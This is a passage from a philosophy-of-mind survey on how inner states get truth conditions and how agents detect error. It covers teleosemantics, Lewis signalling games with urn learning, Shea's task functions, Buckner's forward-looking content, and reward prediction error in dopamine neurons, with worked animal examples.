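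A state is intensional, with an "s", if it represents a thing under one description or guise and not another. This is different from intentionality, with a "t", which means aboutness. Mann and Pain's example is Fred, who reads that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. His two beliefs are true in the same circumstances, but they affect him differently. Davidson was testing for intensionality when he asked whether Malcolm's dog thought of the tree as the oak or as the oldest tree in sight.

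Mann and Pain argue that Hutto and Myin combine two requirements:

- The truth-evaluable criterion: a state with content can be true or false.
- The intensionality criterion: a state with content represents its object in a particular way, so two states can differ in content even if they have the same truth condition.

Mann and Pain think teleosemantics has to answer the first objection, and that Millikan's version does. They concede that theories like Dretske's, which add a function to a correlation, may be open to it. Millikan's theory starts instead from the mapping a signal is supposed to have because its producer and consumer evolved together. This standard doesn't apply to smoke, since nothing produces smoke for anyone to use. It does apply to the frog's signal to snap, so Mann and Pain count that signal as true if the moving dot is a fly and false if it is a shadow.

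They reject the second requirement. Millikan can explain Fred's behaviour with what she calls unicepts, inner structures that each collect information about one thing and help a person recognise it again. Fred has two unicepts for the same man. The name "Twain" activates one, and the name "Clemens" or the sight of his neighbour activates the other. His beliefs have the same content but different vehicles, and only one vehicle connects with his feelings about his neighbour, so guises needn't be part of the content.

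This is a reasonable account of Fred, but it doesn't remove the difficulty about the frog. "There is a fly" and "there is frog food" have different truth conditions, because a poisonous fly makes the first true and the second false. Mann and Pain assume in their example that the signal means "fly". Part of what Hutto and Myin discuss as intensionality is therefore the familiar question of which truth condition the frog's state has, and teleosemanticists can't dismiss that question as an unnecessary demand. Buckner notes that Dretske could separate properties that merely happen to occur together by asking which one the state would respond to if they occurred separately. Dretske accepted that a simple concept doesn't distinguish properties that a law of nature keeps together.

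Piccinini suspects that the remaining dispute is about words, and Mann and Pain raise the same worry. Both sides agree on how the frog's eye and tongue work together and accept that its history makes flies the right target and pellets the wrong one. Hutto and Myin call the snap at a pellet misdirected, while Millikan calls the state behind it false. It is hard to see what calling a frog's state false adds. São Paulo proposes, as a compromise, that organisms have content subject to standards of correctness, but these needn't be standards of truth and the content needn't belong to a representation.

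The difference matters more for the bee's dance. To explain why followers fail when they arrive at a mown field, we have to say where the nectar would have had to be, not just that they were directed at nectar, since a different dance would have sent them somewhere else. Hutto and Myin could describe the target more fully, as nectar two kilometres away in a certain direction. But their description would specify a condition that the world meets or fails to meet, in as much detail as Millikan's truth condition does. It would be hard to explain why that condition is not a truth condition without requiring that the bees also think of the nectar under some guise.

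Hutto and Myin thus deny that simple minds have truth conditions, with or without an interpreter, but their clearest reason concerns how things are presented to an agent. A bee's dance could be false even if the bee had no particular way of thinking about nectar. Having one wouldn't help the bee discover the error either, since Fred can think of his neighbour under two names and be wrong under both.

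## How feedback fixes what a state says, 2004 to 2022

Bees inherit their dances, so a theory of what a dance means can start from a system that already works. Hutto and Myin's doubt about how content could arise at all is easier to examine when signals start out meaningless and the agent has only its own successes and failures to guide it. The philosopher David Lewis described a suitable case in 1969, now known as a Lewis signalling game. A sender observes the state of the world and produces a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. If the act suits the state, both get a reward. Lewis assumed that the players were rational and understood the game. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later replaced their reasoning with natural selection or simple kinds of learning, so the players need not have any thoughts. They need not be separate animals either, and Birch (2014), in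 *Propositional content in signalling systems*, raises the possibility that mental representation can be explained as signalling inside a single agent.

### A code that nobody designed

Imagine a fish in a tank where food falls on the left or right equally often. A sensory part of the fish's brain detects which side the food is on and produces one of two signals, X or Y. A motor part receives the signal, but no other information about the food, and turns the fish left or right. If the fish turns towards the food, it eats. At first X and Y mean nothing, because both are equally likely whichever side the food is on, and neither makes one turn more likely than the other.

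Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, analysed a simple learning rule for games like this. They describe it using urns, which here stand for tendencies in the two parts of the brain. The sensory part has one urn for food on the left and one for food on the right, and each starts with an X ball and a Y ball. The motor part has one urn for X and one for Y, and each starts with a "left" ball and a "right" ball. The sensory part draws a ball from the urn for the side where the food is, and sends the signal on the ball. The motor part then draws from the urn for that signal and turns the fish in the direction drawn. Both balls go back into their urns, and nothing is added if the fish misses. If it eats, each part adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

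The first four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Food | Signal | Turn | Result | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | X | Left | Eats | 51% |
| 2 | Right | X | Left | Misses | 51% |
| 3 | Right | Y | Right | Eats | 56% |
| 4 | Left | X | Left | Eats | 59% |

After round 1, the urn for food on the left contains two X balls and one Y ball, and the urn for X contains two "left" balls and one "right" ball. If food falls on the left again, the fish can succeed through X, with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or through Y, with probability 1/3 × 1/2, so its total chance of success is 11/18, or 61%. If food falls on the right, the chance is 5/12, or 42%, because the fish now has a slight bias towards turning left. The average is just over 51%. By the end of round 4, the chance of success is 65% for food on the left and 53% for food on the right.

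Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of successful rounds approaches 100% as the game goes on. The fish ends up using X for left and Y for right, or the other way round, and if the urns start out even, the two codes are equally likely. The game also has equilibria in which the sensory part produces signals at random and the motor part ignores them. Neither part could do better by changing on its own, but these equilibria are unstable. If X happens to become slightly more common when food is on the left, turning left after X succeeds slightly more often, which in turn makes producing X when food is on the left more successful.

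### Codes that get stuck

This guarantee does not extend to larger games. Suppose that food can also fall in the middle, and that the fish has a third signal, Z, and can swim straight ahead. The sensory part might come to use X for both left and right, and both Y and Z for the middle. After X the motor part can only guess, so the fish eats in two rounds out of three on average. Neither part can improve on this alone. If the sensory part tries Y when food is on the right, the fish swims straight ahead and gets nothing. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved that the expected reward tends to rise during learning and eventually settles, but that learning has a positive probability of ending in imperfect codes like this one.

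A fish can also do well without a code if the states are not equally likely. If food falls on the left nine times in ten, a fish that always turns left will eat 90% of the time. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) reports that simulated populations often evolve to ignore signals in such conditions. Skyrms (2009) points out in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that the equations behind these simulations also describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning, so the result probably matters for learning too.

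Other learning rules do better. *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (Shearer, 2025) notes that it often helps if learners gradually forget or if failures remove balls from the urns. Shearer's own rule gives each signal an urn of balls that stand for states. The sender goes through the signals in a fixed order, drawing a ball from each urn, and uses the first signal whose ball matches the state it has observed. Once the urn for X has filled with "left" balls, a ball drawn from it will seldom match food on the right, which leaves that state for another signal. The receiver chooses among acts in a similar way. Shearer proved that this rule always leads to a perfect code when there are as many signals as states, however unequal the states' probabilities. It can take a long time, though. In a simulation with five states, 99.1% of runs had a success rate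 above 99.9% after ten million rounds.

Under the basic rule, the fish learns only from success. When it misses the food in round 2, nothing inside it changes, so a code can develop in an agent that failure doesn't affect. If failure removed balls, it would change what the fish did next, but the fish still couldn't tell whether the sensory or the motor part was at fault.

### Information without falsehood

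Suppose the fish has learned to use X for left and Y for right, but the water has turned murky and its sensory part now gets the side wrong one time in ten. Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals* describes the information in a signal as a list of numbers, one for each state of the world:

log2 [P(state given signal) / P(state)]

X raises the probability of food on the left from 0.5 to 0.9, so the first number is log2(1.8), or about 0.85 bits. It lowers the probability of food on the right from 0.5 to 0.1, so the second is log2(0.2), or about −2.32 bits. A signal that leaves a state's probability unchanged scores 0 for that state, and one that doubles it scores 1.

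These numbers describe how X changes the probabilities, but they don't make X true or false. Skyrms then defined a signal's propositional content as the claim that one of the states it has not ruled out obtains. In clear water X never occurs with food on the right, so its content is "food on the left". In murky water X rules out neither side, so its content is "food on the left or the right", which is always true. Birch shows that no signal can be false on this account, because a signal that ever occurs in a state has not ruled that state out. This is the disjunction problem again. Counting a state as ruled out when its probability is merely low would bring back the difficulties that led Dretske to require a probability of 1.

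The measure also doesn't reflect whether the signals are useful. Shea and colleagues point out that a signal would carry just as much information if the receiver always responded in the worst possible way. A fish that always turned away from the food would starve, but its signals would have the same values of 0.85 and −2.32 bits.

They therefore define a second kind of content, functional content, which a signal has only if selection or learning keeps the way the agents use it stable. The calculation for X has three steps:

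1. Find the best reward available without signals. If eating is worth 1, a fish that always turns left gets 0.5 on average.
2. Find the states in which the response to the signal does better than this. After X the fish turns left, which is worth 1 if food is on the left, a gain of 0.5, and nothing if food is on the right.
3. Multiply each gain by the probability of that state given the signal, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Here food on the left gets all the weight.

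X therefore means "food on the left", and in murky water it is false one time in ten. As with the vervets' false alarms, the cases where X occurs with food on the right don't affect what it means.

The definition gives a stranger result for the fish that uses X for both left and right. Suppose that, because of early luck, it turns left after X four times in five. When the food is on the right, it then succeeds only one time in five, which is worse than the one in three it could manage without signals, so X means "food on the left". X is then false half the time, even though the sensory part has no other signal for food on the right. If the fish turned each way equally often, X would mean "food on the left or the right" and would always be true. It seems odd that a habit in the motor part decides whether the sensory part's signal is false, though Millikan might accept this, since on her theory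 the consumer's successes determine content.

Birch's own solution is that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the agents' current behavior. A separating equilibrium is a stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. For the fish in murky water, the nearest one is presumably the code it uses in clear water, so X again means "food on the left" and is sometimes false.

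Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, object that the nearest perfect code may be quite unlike the one in use. Suppose the fish that uses both Y and Z for the middle uses Y less often than Z, and nearly always turns left after X. The smallest change that would make its code perfect is to start using Y for food on the right. Birch's rule therefore implies that Y already means "food on the right", although Y occurs only with food in the middle.

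Skyrms and Barrett suggest looking instead at how a signal works when the sender and receiver have the same interests. Some female fireflies copy the mating flash of another species and eat the males that respond. The flash still means that a female is ready to mate, because that is what it accompanies when both sides gain. The two parts of the fish always share an interest in eating, so Y means "food in the middle". All three proposals agree where learning has produced a nearly perfect code, which suggests that success in using signals can provide truth conditions even if no one has yet found the exact rule for assigning them.

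All three proposals also depend on how the theorist divides up the possible states, which Birch calls the partition problem. Vervets sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah, and this is an error only if the model counts leopards and cheetahs as separate states rather than as one state for large cats. Birch has no solution, but suggests that two states might count as one if they always have the same payoff. A pellet and a flake of food may look the same to the fish, but only the flake feeds it, so on this view they are different states. But payoffs in nature depend on very small differences, such as how fresh the flake is, so few real signals would come close to having one state each.

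### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) applies the idea that content explains success to the inner workings of brains. Shea begins with what a system achieves and then asks what its parts represent. A task function is an outcome that meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances.
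2. The system tends to produce the outcome because doing so had good consequences in the past. Natural selection may have favoured it, feedback may have reinforced it through learning, or it may have helped the organism itself to survive and so to go on producing it. (For artefacts, Shea also allows deliberate design.)

Reaching food is a task function of the fish if the fish can reach food from different positions and in different currents, and has learned to because doing so got it fed. Bickhard and Shea both base functions on what helps an organism persist, but Shea treats this as only one of several sources of functions.

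Like any part of a system, X is related to the world in many ways. It correlates with food on the left, a ripple on the surface and a pattern of light on the retina. On Shea's theory, X represents the condition whose correlation with X directly explains how the fish reaches food, given what its brain does with X. Turning left gets the fish fed because there is food on the left. The ripple helps explain this only because ripples correlate with food, so X represents the food and not the ripple.

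The relation that explains success can be a structural correspondence rather than a correlation. In the hippocampus, a brain region, a rat has cells that each fire when it is in a particular place. Connections between these cells correspond to the distances between the places, and if the rat uses the connections to choose a route, that correspondence helps explain how it reaches its destination. Critics of Cummins's theory objected that one can match a structure to almost anything. Shea can reply that only a match the rat's brain uses to perform its task gives its states content.

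On this theory, an agent can acquire content within its own lifetime, perhaps at no definite moment. X means nothing before round 1 and "food on the left" after a thousand rounds, but we need not say in which round the change happened. Feedback's role in creating content is separate from its role in revealing error. When the fish turns left in murky water and finds nothing, X is false because of the meaning it got from earlier rounds, in which turning left after X led to food. Under the basic learning rule, this failure has no effect on the fish.

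### Where learning is heading

Buckner groups Shea's theory with others that use the past to explain why a way of responding became stable. Buckner argues that when animals keep learning, what these theories are meant to explain keeps changing, so the theories should be based on where the learning is heading instead.

Suppose that a combination of features, F, currently triggers a representation N in an agent that lives in environment E. If properly functioning error-correction learning revises N, it is systematically likely to make N a better indicator of a particular property, F+, in E. F+ is the forward-looking content of N. An indicator need not correlate perfectly with what it indicates, so N can have this content even if the agent never becomes infallible.

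Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and said "Look at the big kitty!" Buckner concludes that her concept already meant "cat" and that she had made a mistake, because she was very likely to learn the difference, as most children do, and stop applying the concept to tigers. What the concept had indicated in the past might instead suggest that it meant "cat or tiger", since she had never been able to tell the two apart.

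As an example of how such learning might work, Buckner uses a model of the hippocampus that Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers developed in 1993 and 2001. It is a neural network that learns to predict its own input:

1. Other brain areas supply a highly processed summary of what all the senses are picking up.
2. The network compresses this summary into a middle layer, which has fewer units than the input. It can't store every detail there, so it groups features into clusters. These clusters are the representations.
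3. It uses the middle layer to predict what the input will be next.
4. It compares this prediction with the input that arrives. The difference is the prediction error.
5. It adjusts the strengths of its connections so that similar errors become less likely.

The input itself shows whether a prediction was right, so the network needs no teacher, unlike the child in Dretske's example who learns "bird".

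The network separates similar patterns into different clusters if they lead to different outcomes. William James described a similar effect in 1890, writing that claret and Burgundy had once tasted almost identical to him, but that practice made small differences seem large. The network also merges patterns that predict the same outcomes, because its middle layer has limited room. Over time, its clusters tend to match features that stay together in the environment, often those of natural kinds. Once a cluster is close to such a match, prediction error falls as it gets closer and rises as it moves away.

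Buckner illustrates error detection with a plastic decoy that activates an agent's duck representation. Suppose the agent is a young fox whose duck representation leads it to expect floating, feathers and quacking. The decoy floats but has no feathers and never quacks. The fox's network detects the mismatch and may then give quacking more weight the next time.

Some invented numbers show how this answers the disjunction problem. Suppose that the fox meets 80 ducks and 20 decoys, and at first all of them set off the representation. Given the representation, the probability of a duck is 0.8, and the probability of a duck or a decoy is 1. After some learning, 75 of the ducks and only 2 of the decoys set it off, so the probability of a duck rises to 0.97, and the probability of a duck or a decoy is still 1. "Duck or decoy" is more probable than "duck" at both times, so these probabilities give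 no reason to choose "duck" as the content. But learning has made the representation track ducks rather than decoys, so its forward-looking content was "duck" from the beginning, and it was false of the first decoy.

In 2004, the philosopher Dan Ryder connected content with prediction. On his theory, individual cells in the cortex become tuned to groups of properties that tend to occur together by balancing their inputs and outputs, and a cell represents whatever explains how it reached that balance. Buckner points out that this explanation lies in the cell's past, and instead bases content on the agent's capacity to correct itself.

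Buckner offers this as one of several kinds of content. States that evolution has shaped, or that simple rewards have recruited in the way Dretske described, can have more basic contents, which the network builds on. If a frog could never learn to tell flies from pellets, its state would have no forward-looking content, and so couldn't be false in Buckner's sense. The state in Cott's toads might have such content, if the stings changed the state itself and not just how the toads responded to it.

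### Seeing or line of gaze

Buckner wants the theory to help settle a dispute about what chimpanzees know about one another. In an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues, published in 2000, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited behind doors on opposite sides of an enclosure. The experimenters put food either in the open or behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant. They then raised the doors, giving the subordinate a small head start. A subordinate that went for food the dominant could see risked a beating. Subordinates were more likely to take the food the dominant couldn't see.

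Some researchers conclude that the subordinate represents what the dominant sees. Sceptics reply that it may represent only the dominant's line of gaze, which runs from the dominant's head or eyes to the first opaque object in the way. In this experiment, the dominant's line of gaze couldn't reach the food it couldn't see, so both accounts predicted the same behaviour. Dozens of further experiments on about half a dozen species did not end the dispute.

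Buckner argues that if the representation is of seeing, the animal should be able to learn new signs of seeing unrelated to gaze. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner tested this in ravens in 2016. Ravens hide food differently when another raven is watching, for instance more quickly. The researchers first trained ravens to look through a peephole at food being hidden and then steal it. Later, each raven hid food next to a room from which it could hear recordings of other ravens. The window between the rooms was covered, but a peephole was open. The ravens behaved as they did when another raven was visibly watching, although they could not see any eyes or heads.

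Buckner proposes that the ravens had learned that looking through a peephole and looking through an open window have some of the same results. They then merged their representations of the two situations and applied to peepholes what they already knew about being watched. Buckner takes this to show that the representation was of seeing all along. Some sceptics don't accept this conclusion. A sceptic could also accept that the ravens now represent seeing, but insist that they represented only line of gaze until they learned about peepholes. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows only how the representation changed. A forward-looking theory still has to establish that a later change reveals what the representation was about earlier. But the theory gives researchers a new kind of evidence to look for, which neither side in the chimpanzee dispute had provided.

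### Four objections to forward-looking content

The theory seems circular. The fox's representation is false of the decoy because it means "duck", and it means "duck" because of how the fox corrects its errors. Buckner replies that the network checks for quacking and feathers rather than for a duck, and that it can detect their absence without access to the representation's forward-looking content. This reply removes the circularity from the mechanism, but the definition also requires that learning function properly. If the past selection of learning mechanisms determines what counts as proper, the theory still depends on history.

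On Buckner's account, the representation means "duck" because of what it will come to indicate, and that content explains today's mistake. He argues that this doesn't require the future to cause the present, because each error signal comes from the current prediction and the current input. The direction of learning is something like the solubility of a sugar lump, which is a present fact about the lump even if nobody ever puts it in water. But this direction depends on the fox's surroundings as well as its brain. In a marsh where decoys always had feathers and quacked, the fox might never learn to tell them from ducks. If someone moved the fox there, its representation could change from meaning "duck" to meaning "duck or decoy" before anything inside the fox had changed, much as the meaning of the state in Dennett's vending machine changed when the machine arrived in Panama.

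Buckner argues that an agent can learn something incorrect even if learning determines content, because a bad revision will usually lead to more prediction errors and so won't last. This is a good answer if mistakes keep producing errors. However, *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann 2024) explains that an agent can reduce prediction error by acting as well as by revising its representations. In the paper's example, someone wakes at night, sees a sinister figure in the corner, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. A person who hid under the covers instead might receive no further evidence of error. The nervous deer that runs from every rustle is in a similar position. In such cases, the most likely outcome of learning may be no change. The signalling games show that learning can also get stuck when failures continue. The fish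 that uses X for both left and right goes hungry in one round out of three, but its code may never improve.

Finally, some agents stop learning. Buckner accepts that an agent that could not improve, whatever evidence it received, has no content beyond what it can already tell apart. This is easier to accept for a frog than for a person. Someone who can't form new memories because of damage to the hippocampus can presumably still mistake a decoy for a duck. Buckner could say that properly functioning learning would still correct her, but this again relies on a standard of proper functioning that the theory doesn't supply. An agent that dies before it can learn from a mistake is less of a problem, because the definition requires only that any revision would probably go in a certain direction.

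Pain and Mann also argue that error signals have contents of their own. They apply Millikan's theory to the messages that pass between the levels of a predictive brain. A prediction represents the state of the world, and an error signal represents the difference between the prediction and that state. When a higher level responds to an error signal by adjusting its model, the adjustment helps only if the difference is real. If this is right, a brain can contain states that are about its own errors. But such a signal need not be a thought that one was wrong, any more than a bee's dance is a thought about nectar.

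The signalling accounts and Shea's theory show how a state can acquire a truth condition from success without an interpreter, as long as there is a principled way to divide up the possible states. They allow an agent to register error but don't require it to. Buckner's theory requires it, because an agent that can't respond to evidence of its mistakes has no forward-looking content. The resulting truth condition still depends on the environment and on a standard of proper learning. None of these theories requires the agent to understand error, so the fox can stop stalking decoys without having thought that it was wrong about them.

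## How an agent traces a failure to a false state, 1997 to 2024

A frog flicks its tongue at a small dark shape, but the inner state it expected doesn't come on. There may have been no fly, the tongue may have missed it, or the frog may have caught it but a faulty sensor in its mouth didn't respond. On Bickhard's theory, the frog's expectation was false in all three cases, because the action didn't lead to the expected inner outcome. If the frog's state instead represented the presence of a fly, it would be false only when there was no fly. To do better next time, the frog needs to change something different in each case. For example, if it became less willing to snap at flies whenever its tongue missed, it would soon go hungry.

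### Three suspects and a buzz

Some invented numbers show how much a single failure reveals. Suppose that there is a fly on 80 per cent of the occasions when the frog strikes, that it carries out the strike properly 90 per cent of the time, and that the sensor works 95 per cent of the time. These are independent, and the expected outcome arrives only if all three hold. The frog therefore succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684, and fails with probability 0.316. A strike always fails if there is no fly, so

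P(no fly given failure) = 0.2 / 0.316 ≈ 0.63.

The same reasoning gives a probability of 0.32 that the strike went wrong and 0.16 that the sensor did. The three figures add up to more than 1 because several things can go wrong at once. A missing fly is the most likely cause, but a frog that always assumed it would be wrong more than a third of the time.

Now suppose the frog also listens before it strikes, and hears a buzz 90 per cent of the time when there is a fly and 10 per cent of the time when there isn't. In 100 strikes, it will fail 20 times with no fly and 11.6 times with a fly. Of the failures without a buzz, 18 occur with no fly and 1.16 with a fly, so the probability that there was no fly is 18/19.16, or 0.94. Of the failures with a buzz, 2 occur with no fly and 10.44 with a fly, so the probability is only 0.16.

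| What the frog has to go on | Probability that there was no fly |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 |
| A failed strike | 0.63 |
| No buzz, then a failed strike | 0.94 |
| A buzz, then a failed strike | 0.16 |
| Two failed strikes at the same thing | 0.92 |

After a buzz, the most likely explanation is a bad strike, with a probability of 0.59. A second strike is almost as informative as silence if whatever was there hasn't moved and the two attempts are independent. They aren't independent if the sensor has jammed, because it will fail both times.

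The frog could usually change whatever caused the failure without doing this arithmetic. A mechanism could make it less ready to snap at such shapes after a silent failure, and adjust the aim of its tongue after a failure with a buzz.

### Checking one state against another

The buzz helps because it is evidence about the fly that doesn't depend on the strike. Krystyna Bielecka's book *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019) bases a theory of error on this kind of check. Bielecka shares Bickhard's objection to Fodor, Dretske and Millikan, and her answer is coherence checking, which *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* also defends. That chapter describes the check as purely computational, so the theory doesn't have to assume that something in the system already understands the states. The chapter cites an experiment on zebra finches as evidence that real animals work this way.

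Bielecka and Miłkowski don't count every response to a discrepancy as error detection. Their example is the Watt governor, which regulates steam engines. Its weights spin with the engine and swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which narrows the steam valve and slows the engine. The position of the weights carries information about the engine's speed, but nothing in the governor responds to whether that information is accurate. If a worn joint made the weights swing out too far, the engine would simply run too slowly. A more advanced controller could compare two independent speed indicators and adjust when they disagreed. Bielecka and Miłkowski think such a controller can track the accuracy of its own states, and that this makes truth and falsity causes of what it does.

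This is plausible in simple cases. If the frog's eye and ear each signal whether there is a fly, their signals conflict exactly when one of them is false. Suppose the eye signals a fly when there is only a pellet, and the ear correctly signals that there is no fly. If the eye had been right, there would have been a fly, the ear would probably have signaled it too, and there would have been no conflict. So the falsity of the eye's state affects what the frog does next.

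But the frog would register the same conflict if its ear were wrong and its eye were right. It would register no conflict if both were wrong, which an experimenter could arrange by playing a buzzing sound with every pellet. A mechanism suited to ordinary ponds would then treat the failure as a bad strike and adjust the frog's aim.

In *Is coherence a guide to truth?*, Gładziejewski (2020) discusses cases from cognitive science in which making representations more coherent systematically makes them false. He argues that these aren't real counterexamples, because the claim is only that coherence is a guide to truth when other things are equal. That seems right, but an agent may be unable to tell whether other things are equal, as with the frog that hears the experimenter's buzz and has no reason to distrust its ears.

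A conflict can also arise when neither state is false. If the eye's state means "small dark moving thing", as Neander thinks, and the ear's state means "silence", both are true of a pellet. A mechanism could still detect that the two seldom occur together when there is food, and hold the tongue back. This would help the frog, but it wouldn't detect a falsehood. Whether a check detects falsehood depends on what the states mean, and coherence doesn't determine that. Bielecka and Miłkowski can accept this, since they explain content by biological functions, but their theory then faces the existing dispute over whether the frog's state is about flies, food or small dark things.

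### When the juice doesn't come

Animals' brains respond to the absence of something expected. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed recordings from single neurons in the midbrains of alert monkeys. These neurons release dopamine and connect to many other parts of the brain. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on.

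At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired a burst at the light and didn't respond to the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing fell well below its normal rate when it was due. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing had happened in between to mark the time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when to expect the juice. In later experiments, juice that came half a second early or late produced a burst again. When it was late, their firing also dropped at the usual time.

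Schultz and colleagues explained these results with a method from computer science called temporal difference learning. At each moment, the learner has an estimate V of the reward still to come. The prediction error is

error = reward now + γ × (V at the next moment) − V now,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 1, that a drop of juice is worth 1, and that a trained monkey fully expects juice after the light.

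| Event | Reward now | V at the next moment | V now | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light comes on unexpectedly | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| The juice arrives on time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The three errors match the burst, the lack of response and the dip. The learner then adjusts its estimate by a fraction of the error. If that fraction is a tenth, one missing drop lowers the expectation from 1 to 0.9.

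Similar results have since come from rats. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports recordings from 44 neurons that responded to reward. As a group, they fired less when an expected reward didn't come, and the effect faded as the rats learned not to expect it. Individually, only 7 of the 44 showed a significant change when the reward was missing, compared with 13 when a reward was unexpected.

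The dip shows that things went worse than expected, but not why. In the recordings that Schultz and colleagues used to illustrate it, the juice didn't come because the monkey had responded incorrectly. If the monkey expected a correct response to the light to bring juice, that expectation was still true, and the monkey should have corrected its action instead. Yet the neurons would presumably have behaved the same way if the monkey had responded correctly and the experimenter had withheld the juice.

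Temporal difference learning helps to locate a failure in time. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later. On its first visit, the prediction error occurs at the dead end. Over repeated visits, the low value of the dead end spreads back to the corridor that leads there, and eventually the prediction error occurs as soon as the rat takes the wrong turn. The rat can then learn which choice to avoid, but not whether it chose badly because it misidentified the junction or because it was wrong about where the corridor led.

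An agent also has to find out which feature of a situation was responsible for a failure. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal with a single, all-purpose error signal might learn the wrong lesson, such as approaching food when it is thirsty. They suggest that other brain structures identify what kind of reward was involved. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* reports evidence from brainwave recordings that the brain can compute several prediction errors at once, each based on a different way of representing the task. This might help an agent decide what to blame, because an outcome that is surprising under one representation may be expected under another. But finding several error signals doesn't by itself show how the brain chooses between them.

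### States about other states

In *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, Shea (2012) argues that reward prediction error signals represent other representations. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about the paper, explains metarepresentation with a price tag. A remark that the price is lower than last week's is metarepresentational because it is about the tag's content, whereas a remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is only about its physical form. Shea's test for metarepresentation is whether a state's correctness depends on the content of another representation.

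He thinks reward prediction errors pass this test. The brain represents how much reward an action will bring on average. The error signal represents that this expected amount differs from the reward just received, and by how much. It also directs the brain to revise the expectation up or down. This makes it one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. The signal doesn't require concepts, so a monkey could have it without being able to think about its own expectations.

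A critic could read the signal more simply, as representing only that there was less juice than usual, and Shea discusses how one might deflate his claim in this way. In his favour, the appropriate revision depends on the expectation as well as the juice. After half a drop, an expectation of 0.2 should be raised and one of 0.8 lowered, so no description of the juice alone explains the signal's effect. The critic might reply that the signal needs to be sensitive only to the strength of some connection in the brain, not to what that strength represents. Whether this reply works depends on whether the stored expectation has content. According to Shea's theory, it does, because it helps to explain the monkey's success in getting juice.

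Even if Shea is right, an error signal doesn't mean that the expectation was false. Suppose juice follows the light eight times in ten, and the monkey expects 0.8 of a drop on average. The error will be +0.2 whenever the juice comes and −0.8 whenever it doesn't. Every trial produces an error, even though the expectation is exactly right. Over time the errors average to zero, which is when Schultz and colleagues count a learner's predictions as correct. The brain would therefore have to combine many signals before it had good evidence that the expectation was false. This is compatible with Shea's claim, since on his account the signal represents a difference between the expectation and one piece of feedback. But it makes the signal a weaker form of error detection than its name suggests.

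*100 words on reward prediction error* (2019) rejects the interpretation of dopamine that Shea relies on, because that interpretation treats the brain as a device for maximising reward. On the paper's view, the brain updates its beliefs and selects a preferred course of action. If this is right, Shea would need a different account of what dopamine neurons represent, and any such account would still have to explain the dip at the expected time.

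Pain and Mann extend Shea's claim from reward to the error signals that predictive processing places throughout the brain. They consider the objection that this is circular, because a state about another state can't give that other state its content. They reply that error signals only keep a model accurate, and that the model gets its content from its resemblance to the world. This resemblance could begin with a rough structure the animal is born with. The reply removes the circularity, but it also means that an error signal can't explain what would make the model false.

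### The wrong map, or the wrong place on the map

According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain contains a generative model of how things in the world cause sensory signals. The brain uses this model to predict the next signals, and responds to prediction error. In *Predictive coding and representationalism*, Gładziejewski (2015) argues that generative models are genuine representations because they do the same job as maps. Like a map, a generative model resembles the structure of what it represents, guides its user's actions, and can do so when the things it represents are not directly present. It also lets its user detect its errors. In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) argues that any mechanism that meets these four conditions is representational.

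People discover that a street map is wrong by following it and getting lost, not by flying over the city to compare the two. Gładziejewski, drawing on Bickhard, thinks a brain can likewise test its model by acting on it. Suppose someone mistakes a live tiger for a plush toy and tries to hug it. The model will predict soft fabric and no movement, but the input will be very different, and the large error will make the brain look for another hypothesis.

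A traveller can also get lost with a perfect map if she thinks she is in Upper Manhattan when she is in Brooklyn. Similarly, the person with the tiger may have a model that doesn't distinguish real tigers from toys, or may have misapplied a good model because the light was poor. Gładziejewski acknowledges that a failed action can't show which of these happened. But the brain can respond by changing its model or by choosing another hypothesis from the existing one, and he takes these responses to correspond to the two diagnoses. The brain could still make the wrong change. Errors that recur in many different situations are better evidence against the model than a single error in poor light, so a brain that changed its hypotheses quickly and its model slowly would make fewer wrong changes.

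Predictive processing also allows for unreliable sensors, because the brain estimates how precise each sensory signal is and gives less weight to errors from signals it considers imprecise. In the frog example, if the sensor worked only half the time, a failed strike would raise the probability that there was no fly from 0.2 to 0.31, instead of to 0.63. A frog that estimated this correctly would be right to revise less. But the estimate can be wrong, and a brain that distrusted a good sensor would ignore real errors. Gładziejewski adds that an action can fail because the brain has miscalculated the difference between prediction and input, so prediction error is only a fallible sign of misrepresentation.

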